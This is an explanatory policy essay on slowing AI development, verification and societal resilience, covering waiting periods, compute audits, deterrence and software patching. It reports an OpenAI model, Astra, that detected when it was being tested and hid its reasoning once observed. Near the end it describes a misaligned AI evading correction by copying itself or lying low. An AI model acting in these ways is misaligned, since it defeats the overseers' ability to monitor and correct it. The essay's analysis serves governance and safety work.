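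Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting periods into the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. This is one model of a process nobody has observed, but in it the first measure Amodei proposes falls far short of the year or two he wants.

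### OpenAI's proposed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They want to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

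OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the *i*-th word of a passage of *N* words a probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

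Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that developers already track. But UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss much of the progress that worries people most.

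One of OpenAI's own models, Astra, might already have crossed the company's first threshold. Rodriguez reports that outside testers found Astra could detect that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. In its new statement, OpenAI sets no number for any threshold and does not explain who would enforce the limits.

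### Suspicions from both sides

Both companies have a commercial interest in what they propose. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later. Tech Trenches notes that an October filing for investors had already disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month", that new Anthropic models came out on 9 November, and that the shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay. A company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus, so the delay is probably real, but investors do not seem to have considered it expensive.

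A waiting period would also do less harm to a company with billions in cash than to one trying to catch up. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Economist Alex Tabarrok replied to charges of this kind that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the public is watching the debate over AI. Anthropic had faced the same suspicion in June, when it called for a way to slow down shortly after filing confidentially to sell shares. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who thought the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

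OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and shared standards would impose some of that cost on its rivals. That gives OpenAI a selfish reason to want them, but there is also a good public reason, since a company that expects to lose business by being careful is less likely to be careful next time.

Other critics think the companies are asking for far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams. Christiano wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable",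 mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A pause that also bound those states would answer that objection, but not his argument about AI's benefits.

### Slowing down within one country

Lifland and colleagues set out four ways for the US government to slow its own developers, starting with the simplest:

- Stop all improvement of frontier models for a time, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
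- Reserve most computing power for other purposes, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish.
- Let companies do AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- Set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it.

They recommend the second or the third. The second would leave 5% of computing power for everything else, including work on more capable models. They think the fourth is the best in principle but the hardest to carry out well. One limit they mention is an existential risk of less than 1% a month. A company that stayed just below that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, so even a rule that sounds strict could allow a lot of risk.

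Enforcing a rule about computing power requires knowing what the chips are used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company log every job, its chip hours, and its purpose. The company would sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of computing power normally and 20% under a slowdown.

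Companies would have strong reasons to cheat, for instance by renting chips elsewhere or describing capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen think the basic system would not prevent this cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admitted, though the slowdown would still be large.

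A waiting period is easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially ten days and possibly rising to 90. The hash reveals nothing about how the model works, but any change to the weights would change it, so the auditor could confirm that the model in use matched the hash on file. To catch a company using a model whose hash it never submitted, the auditor would also need logs like those Dean and Larsen describe. Anthropic's 14-day rule has no such public check.

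### What inspectors could see

Governments that don't trust each other would have to rely mostly on physical evidence to verify that a rival had slowed down or stopped. A leading model today takes about 10²⁷ calculations to train. A fairly recent AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 chips would need about 290 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 140 megawatts. Satellites can see buildings and power connections on that scale. Few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could also compare the chips in a data centre with the manufacturers' sales records.

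Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by seeing the building, because a centre that serves customers can also train models. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Developers would keep records of how they had trained it, and inspectors would compare the snapshots from a sample of chips with those records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

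Small sites are harder to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, as many ordinary industrial buildings do. At present it would need 79 years to train a leading model. But if better methods cut the necessary calculations to a third every year, then after four years the same cluster could do it in about one year. Christiano's pause on algorithmic research would address this problem, but research with small experiments is the activity inspectors are least likely to notice.

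MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 shows how far a strict agreement might have to go. It would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a common AI chip from 2022) under international monitoring, and would also restrict research. Sixteen such chips use roughly as much electricity as 20 American homes, so power records would not reveal them and governments would have to track the chips directly. Inspectors could still miss chips sold before tracking began, a stolen copy of a model, or work at military sites they cannot enter.

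### Four strategies for rival states

Under a moratorium, states agree to stop building more capable systems until they know how to build them safely. If it worked, it would remove the pressure to race. But it would have to cover every country with enough chips, and a state that cheated successfully could gain a decisive lead. The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it in 1972. A moratorium on AI would need inspections and a response that states were willing to carry out when inspectors found a violation.

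In a national project, one government combines its country's leading developers and tries to reach transformative AI before anyone else. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project needs no foreign agreement and would end the race between companies at home. If it had a seven-month lead, it could use that time for safety work, whereas five separate companies would probably use it to compete with each other. But a national project would also give a few people control of the country's most powerful technology. Other states would see the danger and might speed up their own work, steal the model or attack.

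In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such attacks and want to use the threat of them to keep the peace. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, first by spying and covertly damaging training runs, then by launching open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing data centres. Because each state knows this, none should try. This requires no formal agreement, but each state must be able to see what the others are doing and make a believable threat.

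Jason Ross Arnold doubted the first of these conditions in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state might miss a breakthrough, or wrongly believe one had happened and attack. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear strike is unmistakable while AI progress is gradual. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied the same year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work with imperfect information and imprecise limits.

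The reply is most convincing for a huge new data centre, which a rival can watch and damage. If a company started letting AI run all its research in buildings it already had, outsiders might see little change. Sabotage also gives only a limited delay. If each attack set a project back three months, the attacker would have to succeed four times a year to keep it from advancing. The last step could also start a war between nuclear powers.

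The AI Futures Project prefers an agreed slowdown. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes, year by year, what might happen if the United States made only good decisions while other countries behaved as they normally would. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin". In the scenario, several frightening advances in the late 2020s lead the US government to realise that it can't control AI while the race continues, and that if it slowed down alone, China could carry on. The plan includes a pause of a couple of years and measures to stop China and other countries from cheating.

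Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the cooperation in the scenario to a fairy tale and says brave leaders are scarcer than AI chips. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, objects to the economics behind the scenario. The scenario puts international agreement before serious American regulation, but Lifland and colleagues, who support the plan, now concede that it may be better to start with American regulation.

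| Strategy | Who must agree | What someone must check | If a party defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Every country with enough chips | That nobody trains a forbidden model, even at a small site | Other states have to stop it or risk falling behind |
| Single national project | One government and its own developers | The project's safety and foreign rivals' progress | A foreign rival races, steals or attacks |
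| Deterrence by sabotage | Nobody, but rivals must believe the threat | Other states' AI projects, through spying | Sabotage, possibly leading to war |
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | First the United States and China | Chips in both countries and their use | The other side can resume the race, having lost some time |

The verified slowdown has an advantage over the moratorium if cheating is likely, because both sides stay near the frontier and a side that cheats gains less before the other responds. But it leaves more risk, because both sides keep the people and equipment to build a dangerous system quickly.

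### The case against slowing down

Slowing down AI development postpones its benefits. About 62 million people die each year, and if more advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean roughly six million preventable deaths. But a pause on new models could leave existing ones in use. Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine, and Semafor expects them to support years of economic growth. The harm from a pause therefore depends on how much the next generations could do that present ones can't, and on how quickly hospitals and companies would put them to use.

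A slowdown can also let less careful developers take the lead. In June, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said Elon Musk "would never slow down". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk supported Amodei's proposal in September. However, he has not backed that support with a commitment that requires sacrifice. This objection is serious for long voluntary pauses but much weaker against a law that binds every American developer, because the objection then applies mainly to foreign developers.

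A third danger is a sudden jump when the limits end. If chipmakers keep producing and researchers keep improving algorithms during a pause, developers will be able to train a far stronger model as soon as it ends. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each doubled every year, developers would have 16 times as much effective computing power after two years. They would skip the intermediate systems that supporters of incremental management hope to learn from. annawang would let training continue during the waiting period partly for this reason. Governments could also lift the limits in stages, with a safety test at each one, although companies and voters may not accept another wait after a long one.

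Finally, whoever runs the slowdown gains power. Officials who decide which models are allowed could favour companies they like or keep the best systems for the state. OpenAI's statement treats competition among many companies as a protection against this. But open competition may not prevent concentration of power, because the winner of a race to superintelligence could gain more power than any regulator. The danger from a slowdown is greatest in the single national project, where one government both builds the system and decides whether it is safe, and smallest with a short waiting period that applies equally to every frontier developer.

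### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's support for chip controls makes this suspicion easy to understand. Controls may lengthen the American lead and so provide more time, but they also give China a reason to see any request to slow down as an attempt to keep it behind.

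The US and Chinese governments still agreed to talk. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Amodei welcomed the incident channel. China is also promoting its own global organisation for AI cooperation.

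Neither government has agreed to slow down, count chips or admit inspectors. The channel could still help with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which did not know for several days whose agents were responsible. A mistake about who was responsible could be far more dangerous between two nuclear powers.

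## Preparing society to withstand failures

If governments don't slow AI down, or a dangerous system appears despite their rules, the damage will depend partly on society's resilience, or its ability to absorb a failure and recover. Wildavsky preferred resilience to anticipation for dangers that nobody can foresee. People who doubt that AI's dangers can be predicted, or contained inside the companies that build it, have made resilience their main policy.

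### The case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience over "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can get powerful AI through policies such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing model weights. They point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Restrictions can also fail suddenly if someone steals or leaks a model. And if a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows.

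Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can train models to refuse all harmful requests. A person who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to trick an employee into revealing a password, and the model usually can't tell which. Email filters, browsers that block fake websites and systems that limit what someone can access with a stolen password work regardless of who or what wrote the email. They therefore expect such defences to help against misaligned AI as well as criminals.

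Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend should be useful however AI develops. Governments would protect the free press, hire technical experts and fund research on risks. They would also set up early-warning systems, require reports of harm, protect whistleblowers and encourage defenders to use AI. More controversially, Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release of models and several competing regulators. They admit that these two policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously.

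### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

Before a flaw in widely used software becomes harmless, someone has to find it, check that it is real and tell the software's maintainers privately. The maintainers then have to write and test a repair, called a patch, and users have to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the other steps.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing began giving selected organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, including some in health care and energy, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. By July the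 partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to an Anthropic figure repeated in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Organisations that repaired their own code could move quickly. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

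The security company VulnCheck has followed the open-source work since then, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 2 November and only 217 recorded fixes. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Comparing findings with fixes is too harsh, because Anthropic (2026) counts candidate flaws before anyone has checked them. The number of fixes may also be too low. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that one of Anthropic's public pages listed 421 patched flaws in September while another listed 202. But even if the true number of fixes is twice VulnCheck's count, maintainers are far behind.

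VulnCheck also traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Most of the others may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have patched them in time, so the count doesn't show whether finding the flaws prevented attacks.

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits try to reduce maintainers' work by writing patches as well as finding faults. Their programme, Patch the Planet, had produced 1,995 findings in 68 projects by 25 October, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). It had also produced 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 accepted changes and found that they had caused 21 new faults, none of which weakened security. Maintainers therefore still have to check each patch, but they have less work than if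 they had received only a warning.

Users must then install the patch before attackers work out from it which flaw it fixes. Google has found at least one criminal operation in which AI turns a new patch into a working attack with no human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Suppose half of a program's users install a patch within two weeks, and half of the rest in the two weeks after that. If the attack comes two days after the patch, about 90% of users are still exposed, however early the defenders found the flaw.

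Keeping software flaws secret doesn't protect users for long. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the team behind OpenSSH, a common program for remote access, as saying that researchers have independently found flaws that AI had already identified. The team now plans to release fixes more often. Hackaday also reports that in November a security firm had to publish a serious flaw in Java early because the details had leaked.

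Defenders need strong models before attackers have them, but developers have trouble telling defenders from attackers. Anthropic offers vetted security teams three levels of access. In one test, its safeguards blocked 46 of 50 tasks at the basic level and none at the next level up. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes an engineer who joined OpenAI's programme by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Using the programme, he took two hours to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Such light checks could admit criminals, but stricter ones would leave some defenders with weaker tools than criminals can get by removing the safeguards from openly available models.

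### Screening, surveillance and stockpiles

For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on what an attacker has to buy. An attacker can learn from a model how to build a virus but still needs the DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Those companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whichever model the attacker used, and even if they used no AI.

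The International Gene Synthesis Consortium estimates that its members, who screen orders voluntarily, have about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes. An attacker could look for a company outside the consortium or disguise the order. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, without making any of them, and found that screening software often missed the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. If each design had an independent 3% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 23 would have an even chance of getting at least one past the software. But the software would also flag about 22 of those orders, so screening could still stop the attacker if companies shared their alerts and somebody investigated.

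Surveillance limits the harm if screening fails. When infections double every three days, discovering an outbreak two weeks earlier means about 25 times fewer people are infected when the response begins. In the United States, the National Wastewater Surveillance System monitors sewage at more than 1,000 sites. It mostly tests for known germs, so it could miss an engineered one unless laboratories also sequenced whatever else was in the samples. The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the system's funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

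Stockpiles have a similar weakness. The US government holds enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, but when Covid-19 arrived it had only about 1% of the protective masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Masks are the better investment for someone who distrusts prediction, because the vaccine works against smallpox and its close relatives, while masks would help against almost any airborne germ, including one nobody had predicted.

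### Emergency response

Reporting an incident helps only if the report reaches someone who can act on it, as the unread email about Australia's Medicare portal showed. The US handles this better in computer security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers are already using and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. According to Hackaday, the list has gained only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, so agencies know which to fix first. On 9 November, CISA added a flaw in certain versions of OpenSSH and gave agencies three days to fix it.

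That arrangement has a named authority, a short list and a deadline. California's and New York's frontier AI laws require reports but give no agency a comparable power to order a company to disconnect a misbehaving system.

Disconnecting an advanced AI system could also be difficult. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, compares advanced AI to Facebook and X, which would be very hard to switch off even if they did more harm than good, because so many people and businesses depend on them. A hospital can shut down an AI system safely only if its staff can still do the work without it. Organisations can check this by rehearsing a shutdown. Every two years, North American power companies practise responding to attacks on the grid in an exercise called GridEx, and about 250 organisations took part in 2023.

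Organisations need to practise recovery. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk, including almost every server that controlled access to its network. One of those servers survived because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected it. Maersk used the data on it to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. A tested offline backup would have given the company the same chance to recover without depending on a power cut.

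### Where resilience runs out

In the formula for the risk left under the default, surveillance and incident reporting raise the chance that people notice a problem and act in time. Backups, stockpiles and repairs reduce *L*, the loss if a disaster happens anyway. But they can do so only if the harm stays limited enough for survivors to use them, and if defenders can keep up with the threat.

Nielsen accepts that people usually do well by allowing innovation and correcting problems as they arise. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term but doubts that it always will. He fears that superintelligence will discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, they are dangerous whether people or misaligned AI systems use them.

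Nielsen doesn't expect safeguards inside models to prevent this, because armies and enthusiasts will want models without them. Removing them may also be easy. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen's example of who might use such a model is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made sarin nerve gas in the 1990s. Its attacks killed dozens of people, but police found enough sarin to kill more than four million. Aum was more competent than many other groups that have wanted an apocalypse, and Nielsen fears that superintelligence could make such competence much more common.

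The number of people with such power matters as much as their intentions. If ten governments can each cause a catastrophe and each has a 0.1% chance a year of doing so, the total risk is about 1% a year. With 1,000 independent groups, each with the same chance, it would be 63%. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that knowledge alone is rarely enough. Nielsen himself notes that plausible home-made designs for nuclear weapons have existed for decades, and that the shortage of fissile material may explain why nobody is known to have built one. Controls on materials are a strong defence while those materials are scarce, but they would fail against a weapon made from ordinary supplies.

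In one case, scientists have already chosen to avoid a risk rather than rely on society to withstand it. Mirror bacteria would be artificial organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in normal bacteria, and some researchers fear that immune systems would not recognise them. Several scientists who had been working towards creating them publicly gave up the work and warned others about it.

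Patching a flaw may stop a criminal who knows only one way in, but a capable AI system that resists correction could look for another, copy itself elsewhere or stay quiet until the search ended. Defenders would probably be using AI too, and if most of them relied on a few models with the same hidden misalignment, the defence could fail just as the attack began. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves object to depending on a few suppliers for this reason. Better security would still help against weaker systems. Hugging Face, for example, detected and stopped OpenAI's agents in July before anyone knew whose they were.

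### Agreement without money

People who disagree about superintelligence mostly agree on these measures. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors in listing their points of agreement. All five want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think defenders should use AI, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and current systems must not control critical infrastructure by themselves.

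They differ on how long such precautions will work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls outside the model to help manage AI's effects even if alignment remains imperfect. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think resilience can supplement alignment research but not replace it. The agreement also doesn't extend to the open release of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor support it as a way of equipping defenders, but it looks dangerous if Nielsen's argument is right.

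Agreement also doesn't guarantee funding for the work. Nielsen distinguishes safety that the market supplies from safety that it doesn't. Companies pay for alignment because it makes their products more attractive, and he thinks much alignment research has therefore sped up the race to superintelligence. Training with human feedback, for example, helped make ChatGPT a success. Nobody earns a comparable profit from defending a water system or keeping an outbreak from spreading, so people who do such work tend to have less money and prestige. He wants more effort put into defence and governance outside AI companies, though he admits he can't see a complete path to safety that way.

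The money that does arrive can go to the wrong step. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers cyber defenders $1 billion in credits, but according to Exame this is six months of subsidised access to OpenAI's tools, not cash. The tools can help write patches as well as find flaws, but credits don't cover a volunteer maintainer's living costs. One per cent of that sum in cash would pay about 65 maintainers $150,000 each for a year.

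Governments could pay for what the market neglects, but prevention is easy to cut because voters rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and would welcome it if fear of AI made them spend more. But five years after Covid-19, a much stronger warning than anything AI has yet produced, the White House proposed cutting the sewage testing introduced in response to the pandemic.
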